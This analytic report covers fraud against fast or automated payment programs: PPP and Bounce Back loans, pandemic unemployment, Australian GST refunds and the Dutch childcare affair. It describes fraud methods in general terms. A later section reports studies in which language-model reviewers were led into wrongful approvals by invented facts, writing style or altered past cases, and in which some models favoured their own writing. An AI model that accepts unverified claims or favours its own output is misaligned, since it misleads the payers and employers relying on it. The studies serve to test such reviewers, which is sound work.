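Fraudsters can also learn to manipulate the totals that insurers monitor. Medicare tracks the share of patients each hospice discharges alive, because a high share suggests that the hospice is enrolling people who aren't dying. Prosecutors say that a California hospice owner who was worried about this figure paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 a name for the details of people who had just died. He then allegedly back-dated records and billed for a few days of care for each, so that more of his patients would appear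 to have died. If so, Medicare's monitoring raised the cost of manipulation from almost nothing per claim to at least $1,000 per name.

For skin grafts, Medicare instead reduced the reward by cutting its payment rate. Providers billed over $4 billion for one company's grafts in two and a half years, and Medicare paid more than $2 billion. The company charged up to $1,450 per square centimeter, and providers and marketers could keep $500 to $600 of that. Since January 2026, Medicare has paid $127 per square centimeter.

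The California drug case comes closest to showing what happens when a human check is removed. The state's Medicaid program had suspended prior authorization for some drugs while it moved to a new payment system. Between May 2022 and April 2023, one pharmacy billed it $269 million for expensive generics that would previously have needed authorization, including pain creams and an over-the-counter vitamin, at thousands of dollars each. Nobody knows how much the group would have stolen if the check had stayed in place, so the case doesn't measure the check's value. Software that could only approve or refer would at least have required a medical justification for each prescription. But a nurse practitioner was already signing prescriptions for patients she had never examined, and she could presumably have supplied the justifications too.

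## Loans, benefits and tax refunds paid on the applicant's word

A health insurer's software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the treatment. In 2020 several governments went without even that kind of check and paid businesses and unemployed people on self-declaration, which means accepting an applicant's statement without independent proof. Three of the four programs compared here were responses to the pandemic, and the fourth was an ordinary Australian tax refund. None was strictly approve-only, since a lender or agency could also refuse people, but a plausible application brought money quickly, often without anyone verifying it.

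### Paycheck Protection Program loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses $793 billion through private lenders in 2020 and 2021. A borrower stated how many people it employed and what it paid them, and could usually borrow two and a half months of payroll. The government guaranteed the loans, and forgave them if the borrower spent the money mainly on wages. It required lenders to verify little. Lenders made $36.2 billion in processing fees, according to CFO Dive.

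Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for loans that did not fit other records. They used four main warning signs:

- The business was not in official registers.
- Several businesses had borrowed from one residential address.
- The loan implied improbably high pay per employee.
- The business had reported a very different number of jobs to another government program.

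The third sign works because loan size depended on payroll. For example, a $50,000 loan for three employees implies that each earns $80,000 a year, which would be odd for a nail salon in a town where such workers earn $30,000.

*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Griffin and Kruger's university, reports that 12 percent of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one warning sign. These loans made up only about 8 percent of the money lent, so they were smaller than average. Among loans from fintechs, which lend mainly online, 23 percent had at least one warning sign.

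The share of fintech loans with warning signs also grew, from about 10 percent in the early stages to more than 40 percent by the end of the third round, according to a 2021 draft of the study reported in American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. People may have been learning which lenders asked few questions, or honest businesses may have mostly borrowed in the first weeks, leaving a larger share of cheats among later applicants. Fintechs' share of the lending rose over the same period. A borrower needed only one lender to say yes, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, so anyone a cautious bank turned away could try a less cautious lender.

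The $64 billion is the total for suspicious loans, not proven fraud, and the 2021 draft put it at $76 billion. Some of these borrowers were surely honest, since a couple might run two real businesses from one house. The total could also miss some fraud, because a borrower who told both government programs the same plausible lie might trigger none of the four signs.

The fintech industry objected that its customers were different. Future Nexus' *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program*, a newsletter article, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that one in four Black-owned businesses used fintechs to apply. More than 90 percent of large banks' lending under the program went to existing clients, compared with 30 percent for fintechs. A bank that has handled a firm's payroll for years already knows a good deal about it. The difference in customers could explain why more fintech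 borrowers were unregistered or worked from home. It explains less well why job counts were contradictory, or why Griffin and colleagues found all four signs concentrated in certain fintechs, a pattern supported by seven further measures.

The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* puts more of the blame on the government, which in effect told lenders that all that mattered was getting the money out, and did little checking itself.

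### Pandemic unemployment benefits

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom regular unemployment insurance did not cover. For the first nine months, applicants certified their own work history and attested that COVID-19 had stopped them from working, and the state paid them on that basis. In the regular program, state staff review the application and may contact the employer, but many of the new claimants had no employer.

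States could still have checked who was applying. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed them about this in 2023. By the end of May 2020, when most states had begun to pay, 54 percent of those that responded had verified government-issued ID, and the same share had used data analytics. These shares peaked at 85 percent for ID checks and 92 percent for data analytics. Some states applied a new check only to new claims, so people they had already approved could keep certifying their own eligibility every week. One payment GAO examined came from a claim whose email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments.

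Much of the fraud was organized. Officials told GAO that foreign crime groups had attacked the system relentlessly, and the Secret Service said that international groups were using stolen identities to file claims. Labor Department officials said a successful claim could pay a large sum at once. A group that found a state with weak checks could file again under another name without publicizing its method.

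GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all the unemployment programs totaled $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against federal databases and used a statistical model to fill gaps. The Labor Department replied that the method probably overstated the total. GAO had earlier arrived at a figure of more than $60 billion by a cruder method, applying the low end of the regular program's fraud rate to all the spending.

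States had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023 and had recovered $1.2 billion. The $5.3 billion is a minimum, because it includes only claims that a state found and formally determined to be fraud. Even if the Labor Department is right that the older, lower estimate is closer to the truth, states confirmed less than a tenth of the fraud.

### Bounce Back Loans

The United Kingdom's Bounce Back Loan Scheme opened on May 4, 2020, and provided 1.5 million loans worth £47 billion. A business could borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, to a maximum of £50,000. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) explains that applicants declared their own turnover and stated that the pandemic had affected them and that they could repay. Lenders had to confirm each applicant's identity and run their usual checks for fraud and money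 laundering, but they did not have to verify the declarations. The government guaranteed the whole loan. The top civil servant at the business department would not proceed with the scheme without a formal order from the minister.

Applicants could learn what the system accepted without probing it, because the rules were public and lenders were not required to check turnover. The state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, later ranked overstated turnover as its greatest fraud risk. The department nevertheless decided not to focus its investigators on businesses that had overstated turnover by less than 25 percent, unless there were other signs of fraud. Some of these overstatements were honest mistakes, but the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021) warns that prioritising cases this way could weaken deterrence.

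A business was allowed only one loan, but for the first month lenders had no shared way to check whether an applicant had already borrowed elsewhere. A check became available on June 2, but the scheme did not require it until June 25, and by the time it was in place 61 percent of the money had been lent. The British Business Bank and the department estimated that up to 2.3 percent of the applications approved before June 2 were duplicates. Lenders made about 699,000 loans worth £21.3 billion in the first month, so that would be up to about 16,000 duplicate loans, worth about £490 million if they were of average size. A warning for inactive companies followed in July, after 69 percent of the money had been lent.

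Estimates of the total fraud have fallen over time:

| When | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | £4.9 billion, 11% of loans | 119 of 1,067 sampled loans showed signs of fraud |
| October 2021 | 7.5% of loans | Same sample; 80 loans after lenders supplied more information |
| December 2025 | Up to £2.8 billion, fraud and error | Government estimate |

The last figure comes from HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of Tom Hayhoe, the UK's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner. By then, lenders had flagged £1.9 billion of loans as suspected fraud. The first estimate was too high in one respect, because it assumed the government would lose the full value of every fraudulent loan, but it left out overstated turnover. The government's counter-fraud authority believes the true level is above the current figures, because the scheme's controls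 do not always detect inflated turnover or money spent on private purposes. The fall in the figures is therefore reassuring about invented businesses and stolen identities, but much less so about real businesses that exaggerated their turnover.

### Sales-tax refunds in Australia

An Australian business collects a 10 percent goods and services tax on its sales and gets credit for the tax it pays on purchases. If the credits exceed the tax collected, the tax office refunds the difference. From late 2021, large numbers of people registered fake businesses and claimed refunds for purchases they had never made.

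Users promoted the method on TikTok and Facebook, according to Information Age's *ATO officials terminated over TikTok GST fraud*, and the tax office investigated 150 of its own staff over suspected involvement. The posts described a kind of claim that had already been paid, which made them much more useful than the Reddit posts in Das and colleagues' study, where visa applicants were mostly trying to understand refusals. The tax office later estimated that more than 57,000 people took part. About 30 percent tried a second time and 10 percent a third. The Australian National Audit Office reports that the tax office found the posts in April 2022 but does not know when they began to circulate, so no one can say how many of the 57,000 learned the method from them. Some people had not chosen to take part, because others had stolen their identities or coerced them.

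In January 2022 the tax office's software began scoring refund claims from 0 to 1 by how likely they were to be wrong, and the number scoring at least 0.8 rose quickly.

| Month in 2022 | Refund claims scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|
| January | 9,732 |
| February | 17,084 |
| March | 31,537 |
| April | 35,642 |
| May | 19,758 |
| June | 13,027 |
| July | 6,813 |

Until April, however, a high score did not automatically stop a refund. The number of claims staff examined depended on how much work each team had planned, not on how many claims the software flagged, and the flagged claims soon exceeded what staff could handle. In April the tax office launched Operation Protego, stopped every refund with a high score and moved about 470 people onto the work. It had received other warnings earlier, with tip-offs rising since July 2021, new business registrations since November and reports from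 banks since December, but it had no procedure for responding to fraud on this scale.

An approve-only pathway would fail in the same way if it paid referred applications whenever reviewers were too busy to check them. Referral protects the payer only if no money is paid before the review.

By June 2023 the tax office had billed participants for A$2.0 billion and had stopped another A$2.7 billion before payment. By the end of August it had recovered A$123 million. The A$2.0 billion is the total of claims the office identified, averaging about A$35,000 per person, so it is firmer than the British and American estimates but leaves out any claims the office missed.

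### Automation, missing checks, guarantees and volume

Missing checks are the best-supported cause of fraud in these programs. GAO found higher fraud rates in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the other unemployment programs, although the same states ran them all during the same emergency. Part of the gap may be due to who was claiming, because a self-employed person's lost work is harder to confirm under any rules. HM Treasury reports that a small British fund for zoos cut its estimated rate of fraud and error from 15.8 to 1.68 percent after auditors prompted it to strengthen its controls.

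The British furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, does not fit this explanation well. It allowed 72 hours for checking applicants' details before payment, yet its estimated rate of fraud and error was 8.7 percent, close to the rates for Bounce Back Loans. The National Audit Office warns that the two schemes' rates are not fully comparable. The furlough rate may have been this high despite the checks because checking an employer's details does not reveal whether its staff are secretly still working.

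The effect of guarantees is harder to isolate by comparing programs, because in all four the body that approved the payment was spending someone else's money. Lenders had the government's guarantee, American states were paying the new unemployment benefit from federal funds, and Australia's sales tax revenue goes to its states. Kruger told his university that a program should not use middlemen who lose nothing from fraud. But every lender in the Paycheck Protection Program had the same guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain why suspicious loans were concentrated in certain fintechs. British lenders also reported blocking £1.97 billion of fraudulent applications despite having little to lose, though the National Audit Office could not vouch for the figure.

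Another British scheme guaranteed 80 percent of each loan instead of 100. About 4 percent of the money lent under it is in default, in arrears or already reclaimed from the government, compared with 27 percent for Bounce Back Loans. But its lenders also checked whether the business was viable, and its loans were larger, so the guarantee may account for only a little of the difference. Most of the 27 percent probably comes from ordinary business failure.

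Automation did harm where it paid quickly without checking anything that mattered. According to the National Audit Office, Switzerland's emergency loans also had a 100 percent guarantee, but Swiss banks used automated systems to check details such as turnover, and a central system checked for multiple applications. Software can check a declaration against a record as quickly as it can accept the declaration unchecked, if the record exists. In Britain there was often no such record, because small companies do not have to file profit and loss accounts.

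The high volume of claims during the emergency made the problem worse in the United States, where Labor Department officials named heavy workloads, inexperienced staff and haste among the causes. Australia had no comparable emergency when its refund fraud surged, and the false claims themselves created the high volume there.

### What delay would have cost

Britain had already opened a slower scheme in March 2020, but its strict criteria soon produced a backlog of small businesses. In mid-April, a survey of accountants suggested that a third of businesses would probably not be able to get enough cash to last more than two weeks of lockdown. Bounce Back Loans usually reached a bank's existing business customers within one to three days. The British Business Bank defends Bounce Back Loans on these grounds and points out that they supported more than a quarter of the country's smaller businesses.

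The survey recorded accountants' fears, not how many firms a delay would have closed, so the value of speed remains a matter of judgment. Fraud and error of £2.8 billion across 1.5 million loans comes to about £1,900 per loan. Suppose two weeks of checking would have prevented all of it but closed one borrower in 20. Speed was then the better choice if each closure would have cost the country more than about £37,000. If the delay would have closed only one borrower in 200, that threshold rises to about £370,000.

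The case for speed was strongest in the first weeks. Roughly £26 billion of the loans went out after the first month, still on self-declared turnover, and the scheme stayed open until March 2021. In a survey that month, about 30 percent of borrowers said they had taken the loan for financial security. Hayhoe recommends that ministerial orders to accept such a risk lapse after four months unless ministers renew them. Switzerland's scheme opened almost six weeks before Britain's, which weakens the argument that checks necessarily cause delay.

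For someone without wages, even a short wait can mean missed rent. As a partial compromise, most American states paid the minimum amount of the new unemployment benefit at first, then recalculated it once claimants had documented their earnings. This got some money to honest people quickly and reduced how much someone could initially get from a false claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

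Since long before the pandemic, the Dutch tax office has paid allowances for rent, health insurance and childcare in advance, based on what applicants report, and settled the exact amount later. In April 2013 Dutch television revealed that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians into the country to register an address, claim allowances and leave. The known losses were only a few million euros, but politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax office set up a team that year to pursue childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organizing fraud.

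The team often treated every parent who used a suspect agency as a suspect. Officials stopped benefits before establishing any wrongdoing, and parents who could not prove they had paid a small contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

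The committee treated the Bulgarian case as an important but not the sole cause of the political pressure for tougher enforcement. The practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall was older than the scandal, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld it until 2019. A harsh new law on benefit fraud had taken effect in January 2013, three months before the broadcast. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), likewise blamed parliament, government and the courts.

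Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model used in the affair that scored childcare benefit applications for risk and counted foreign nationality against the applicant. Staff then reviewed the high-scoring files without knowing why the model had picked them. Such a referral gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious, which Canada's immigration department tries to prevent. The Bulgarian scheme had mainly exploited the rent and health insurance allowances, so most of the parents who suffered in the crackdown had no connection with the fraud that helped to prompt it.

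## Generated evidence and AI reviewers

Instead of paying on an applicant's word, a payer can ask for evidence, such as a receipt, an invoice or a photo of the damage. Applicants now usually send it as an image or a file. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, points out that employers repay expenses and insurers pay for damaged cars based on pictures. Generative AI can now fabricate such pictures convincingly.

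Some organizations have begun using a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, instead of a person to review the evidence in applications. The wording of an application can sway the model's decision even if the facts stay the same.

### Cheaper false evidence

Forging a receipt used to take some skill, so it was rarely worth the trouble for a small claim. AI makes faking evidence easier, so cheating is now worthwhile for more people, many of whom probably have a real policy and a real loss. Debevoise gives the example of a photo of minor car damage, edited with AI to make the damage look worse. The car, the owner and the accident in such a claim are all genuine, so the claim passes consistency checks.

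Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, reports that fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims. It sees "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance. *The White Lie Effect*, by Admiral, another British insurer, describes a photo of a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged, and a photo of a damaged car that someone had edited to show a different number plate so they could claim twice. Only one of Admiral's five examples of faked images explicitly mentions AI. Others involved Photoshop or pictures of damaged luggage from the internet, and Admiral calls many of the images it receives amateurish.

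Court cases are harder to find. According to a summary on the blog 0dev, which is a weak source, a court in Hunan sentenced a man to a year in prison for using AI-edited photos of rotten fruit to get refunds. He obtained over 16,000 yuan (a little more than $2,000) from online shops that refund buyers without asking for the goods back. The shopping platforms temporarily blacklisted his whole county as high-risk, including honest buyers.

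In the United States, the $703 million Medicare case described earlier allegedly involved AI-made recordings of patients consenting to treatment. In *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud*, Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Troy Health used an AI platform to enroll more than 300 Medicare patients in a single day without their knowledge. They also had ChatGPT fill in the standard American claim form with invented data. Organized fraudsters could produce paperwork in bulk long before generative AI, which mainly gives ordinary customers the same ability. The New York medical center convicted in 1988, for example, had computers producing charts for imaginary visits.

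### What the insurers counted

Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. That total is not comparable with earlier years because it is the first to include Direct Line, an insurer Aviva bought that July. Admiral's detected fraud rose by 71 percent, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million. Both companies counted their own cases, and neither says how many involved AI.

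Admiral attributes its increase partly to customers exaggerating and partly to its own better detection. Allianz UK operates in the same market, and its customers have access to the same image software, but its savings from fraud detection grew by only 10.5 percent, to almost £174 million (Recamara, 2026, *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*). That figure includes fraud in taking out policies as well as in claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Admiral's 71 percent increase is specific to Admiral.

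Companies that sell security software report more dramatic trends. Amador Medina and colleagues repeat one vendor's claim that voice-cloning attacks on insurers rose 475 percent in a year, but they don't give the number of attacks. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* describes a surge in fraudulent receipt images at one insurer, which had asked SAS for a solution. Neither report is a good guide to how common such fraud is.

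Counts of detected fakes also leave out the successful ones, and there may be many. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, found that experienced professionals spotted AI-manipulated damage photos only about half the time, no better than guessing. Off-the-shelf detection tools gave mixed results. An insurer's count could therefore rise because its staff got better at catching fakes, or stay flat while its losses grew.

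Suspicion can also hurt honest customers. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports this concern from the director of investigation at a firm that looks into insurance claims. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain a faked photo. A detection tool that catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent of genuine photos would flag 90 dishonest customers and 495 honest ones.

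On an approve-only pathway, those 495 people would get a referral instead of a refusal. But a reviewer who can't tell a fake photo from a real one needs other evidence. Debevoise suggests, among other things, a live video call in which the customer points the camera where the insurer asks. It also warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims.

### When a language model decides

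Fixed rules check amounts, dates and codes. A language model can also take account of whatever the applicant writes, including things it should ignore.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested AI models on 130 fictional requests for refunds, insurance payments, bank services and university decisions. Each request lacked one required piece of evidence, so the written rules called for a denial. The models saw a sheet of verified facts and a note from the customer, clearly labeled as unverified. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that added no facts raised wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. When the models decided without reasoning first, an invented fact that filled the gap raised wrongful approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points, in effect because the models accepted the customer's word where the rules required proof.

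Reasoning reduced this effect in three of the four model families. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more advanced model, approved none of the 130 requests, although it had helped to select them. An instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified worked well for three families, but it made one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, turn down some requests that the verified facts supported. Yao and colleagues recommend adding new evidence to the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed it. Documents can also contain text aimed at the AI reader rather than at a person.

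Even writing style can change a decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took 1,000 complaints from American consumers about financial companies and had two models each rewrite them in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time. The effect of changing relevant facts was at least 49 times as large as the largest gap between the styles of different social groups.

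These small percentages matter more if people can try again. One of the systems, GPT-5-mini, awarded money to 11.4 percent of the versions it read. For 22.9 percent of complaints, it awarded money to some versions and not to others, so at least that share could have won money in some wording, twice the average rate. Some rewrites altered a fact that mattered. One AI auditor flagged 3.3 percent of a sample for this, and another flagged 11.7 percent. But when Priest excluded the flagged versions, the other two systems' decisions remained almost as inconsistent.

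Priest also tried having a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. The rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's preference for educated styles by 94 percent and for wealthier styles by 87 percent, and left it almost as sensitive to the facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it did not make decisions on individual complaints detectably more consistent.

Writing style can also affect models' loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 artificial loan applications and varied one feature at a time. When the finances were the same, formal writing or error-free English raised some models' approval rates, in one case by 3.5 percentage points. The models rarely cited the writing as a reason, so a lender who checked their written explanations would probably not notice the effect. *Language Models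 Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) reports that models' disability benefit assessments share some faults with those of human professionals.

An office may also show the model similar past cases as examples. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changing the recorded outcome of those cases from denial to approval raised one model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past outcomes reduced the effect but did not remove it. If an office uses its own unreviewed approvals as examples, lies that won approval in the past could mislead the model even without retraining.

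### Which AI wrote the application

The most detailed evidence on how AI reviewers respond to AI-written applications comes from hiring. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, matched ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs each. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of the same models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. They scored every combination four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. Because each candidate had 11 letters, a consistent difference between the letters' scores had to come from the writing.

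When evaluators saw only the letter, candidates scored 0.45 points above their own average with letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.53 points below it with letters written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop. The differences shrank when evaluators also saw the CV.

| | Letter alone | Letter and CV |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the most favored writer | 0.45 points | 0.12 points |
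| Agreement between evaluators on the best letter (1 is perfect) | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Evaluator least sensitive to the writer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Evaluator most sensitive to the writer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |

Pagan and colleagues tested how this could affect a shortlist by giving the stronger 25 candidates for each job letters from one model and the weaker 25 letters from another. In the worst pairing, the choice of model pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. About two lost their places even when everyone used the same model, because adding any letter changes the order of candidates with similar scores.

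Similarity to the job advertisement raised a letter's score by far the most. Evaluators also favored letters that were easy to read, used longer words and had an assertive tone, and they marked down letters with many paragraphs or an angry or neutral tone. These features explained the scores almost as well as knowing which model had written the letter, so there was little sign that evaluators recognized a hidden signature in a model's writing.

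This makes Pagan and colleagues cautiously optimistic, because an employer can monitor such features without understanding a model's internal workings. They also advise employers to choose an evaluator that is less sensitive to the writer, and to keep writing help separate from screening. They did not test a correction. Adjusting for similarity to the advertisement could be difficult, because a suitable candidate's letter should resemble it to some extent. Employers also need to test evaluators on the documents they will use, because Gemini 3.5 Flash went from most to least sensitive when the CV was added.

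Some models favor their own writing. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. The study included no human-written letters. Xu, Li and Jiang, cited by Pagan and colleagues, found that models preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent human-written ones 67 to 82 percent of the time. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted.

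### From hiring to payments

These hiring results apply to an approve-only payment system only if a language model makes the approval and the applicant's writing affects it. Canada's visitor visa model is a decision tree, so it does not meet the first condition. Even with a language model, the effect may be small if the decision rests mostly on verified records, since the CV alone cut the largest advantage in Pagan and colleagues' study by about three-quarters. A tenth of a point also matters only to applicants already close to the threshold.

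Employers compare candidates for a limited number of places, so when one candidate gains a place, another loses it. A payment system usually compares each application with a fixed threshold, so writing that the model favors would add approvals without displacing other applicants.

Pagan and colleagues worry most about strong candidates who never reach an interview, and they expect the interview to catch weak ones who do. On an approve-only pathway, the more serious error is paying an ineligible person whose writing scores well, because no interview follows. An eligible person whose writing scores badly still gets a human decision.

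The tests on complaints, refunds and loans were closer to payment decisions, but they were simulations in which no real applicant stood to gain. Most also used small or older models. GPT-6.1-Sol's result suggests that stronger models may be less likely to accept unsupported claims, though a company with millions of small claims to process may prefer a cheaper model.

### Honest applicants use AI too

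The same tools also help people who qualify. Someone who struggles to write in English can have a chatbot correct her loan application, which removes a disadvantage unrelated to her finances. Another applicant might learn from the chatbot that he left out a required document. In both cases, the approval software may approve more applications without making more mistakes.

In the hypothetical office described earlier, the software approved 70 percent of 9,500 eligible applicants and 4 percent of 500 ineligible ones. Suppose AI help raises the approval rate for eligible applicants to 80 percent and leaves the rate for ineligible ones unchanged. The software's overall approval rate rises from 66.7 to 76.2 percent, and wrongful refusals fall from 228 to 152. When 60 percent of the ineligible applicants learned to pass, the overall rate rose only to 69.5 percent. Honest improvement can therefore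 raise approvals more than widespread cheating does, so a manager cannot infer manipulation from the approval rate. The office would have to check whether the people it approved qualified.

Even honest use of AI can make applications less informative. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of the website Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI writing caused highly able workers to be hired 19 percent less often, because good cover letters no longer set them apart. This is probably less of a problem for insurance claims, because a claim only has to state what happened, while a cover letter is partly a sample of the applicant's ability.

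A chatbot may also state something that did not happen. In an opinion article, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) notes that consumers increasingly use generative AI to navigate claims. A woman with a real water leak might ask a chatbot to make her claim more persuasive and send the result without noticing that it has added a ruined carpet. Debevoise explains that many property policies let the insurer refuse the whole claim over an intentional misrepresentation, but hers would be careless. When the proof of fraud is uncertain, insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and deny the rest, whereas software that approved her claim instantly would pay for the carpet too.

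## Relying on information that is hard to fake

Software that instantly pays for a carpet the chatbot made up is relying on the customer's description, which is easy to change. The insurer could require a higher score for instant payment. It could also give the description less weight in the score and give more weight to a plumber's confirmation of the leak.

### Why uneven faking matters most

Data that is easy to fake can still be useful if everyone inflates it by the same amount. If every applicant adds ten points to their score, the office can subtract ten to recover the true score. But if some add twenty points and others add none, the office can't tell whether a high score comes from a strong applicant or a skilled faker.

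Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight such data should get. In their model, an office sees

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is the applicant's honest data, *γ* is her ability to game the system, *m* measures how easy this kind of data is to manipulate, and *β* is the weight the office gives the data. The formula includes *β* because people fake more when faking earns them more. The office wants its decision, such as the size of a credit limit, to match *η*.

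In one example, honest data and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. The errors below come from Frankel and Kartik's formula, scaled so that ignoring the data gives an error of 1.

| How the office sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody will fake | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
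| Chooses the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An office that assumes applicants are honest does no better than one that treats them all alike. Repeatedly re-estimating helps a great deal but still gives the data too much weight. Giving the data less weight makes it more reliable, because applicants have less reason to fake it.

The best weight is hard to keep. When the office sets it at 0.59, applicants fake less, and the data improve so much that a new estimate would suggest 0.74. Raising the weight to match would bring the faking back. A bank may have to raise it anyway, because it loses business if it uses credit data less fully than its rivals do. A benefits agency can keep the weight low because it has no rivals.

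As gaming ability varies more among applicants, the best weight falls toward zero. In the example, it drops to about 0.42 if the spread doubles and to 0.16 if the spread is ten times as large. The advice can reverse if the office values gaming ability itself. An insurer has no use for a claimant's skill at describing water damage, but a college might value skill at preparing for a test, since a student who has it may also do well in later courses.

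Frankel and Kartik's model has one kind of data. The economist Ian Ball extended the approach to several kinds, with people who differ in how easily they can fake each one. Under certain conditions, the best rule in his model also responds less to every kind of data than the rule that repeated re-estimation would reach.

### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

To use this advice, an office needs to know how easily people can fake each piece of data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi, which they report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and more fully in the revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

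The experiment imitated apps that make small loans in Kenya based on how people use their phones. Borrowers had already learned to exploit such apps. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a man who studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

The researchers could not legally make loans, so their app paid people according to its guess about a personal characteristic, such as income. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and proceeded in three steps:

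1. In some weeks, the app paid everyone the same amount regardless of what they did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, it rewarded one behavior at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. How far people changed their behavior showed how costly the change was.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people who used their phones like, say, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule and others a rule adjusted for manipulation costs. Some saw the exact weights and a calculator, while others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

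Texts were far cheaper to manipulate than calls. The table gives the estimated cost of 20 extra actions in a week and shows how the two rules for guessing income used each behavior.

| Behavior | Cost of 20 extra a week | Weight in standard rule (cents per action) | Weight in adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 7 cents | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 7 cents | 0.07 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 11 cents | 0 | −0.12 |
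| Calls made | 96 cents | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The adjusted rule cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters and left the weight on calls nearly unchanged. Some behaviors hardly changed, whatever the incentive. According to the 2026 online appendix, the hardest to change was the share of time a person spent within half a kilometer of the research center. People also differed in their skill at gaming the rule, as Frankel and Kartik's model assumes. Someone at the 90th percentile could change behavior twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

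When participants knew the rule, the adjusted version's typical error in payments across all the characteristics was $4.13, 11 percent lower than the standard rule's $4.64. For income alone, the error was 5 percent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23 percent, while publishing the adjusted rule instead raised it by only 9.3 percent.

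When the rules were secret, the two performed about equally well because participants guessed badly at what was rewarded. Their behavior moved in the rewarded direction only 38 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when they could see the weights. The adjustment is therefore most useful to an office whose rule is public or likely to leak.

In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, reducing the weight on easily faked data worked better than dropping the data altogether, which threw away useful information. Few offices could run a similar experiment, but asking people to predict the results costs less. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and the difficulty of changing each behavior implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. That is enough to separate texts from long phone calls but probably not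 to set precise weights.

The experiment is the best evidence that this defense works on real people, though it tested the defense under easy conditions. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so neither rule predicted income well. The participants were ordinary phone users who were allowed to manipulate their phone use and could gain at most about $10. A man with 30 SIM cards can fake his phone use more easily, and an office that measured only ordinary customers would underestimate how much he could manipulate.

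### Approving some unqualified people on purpose

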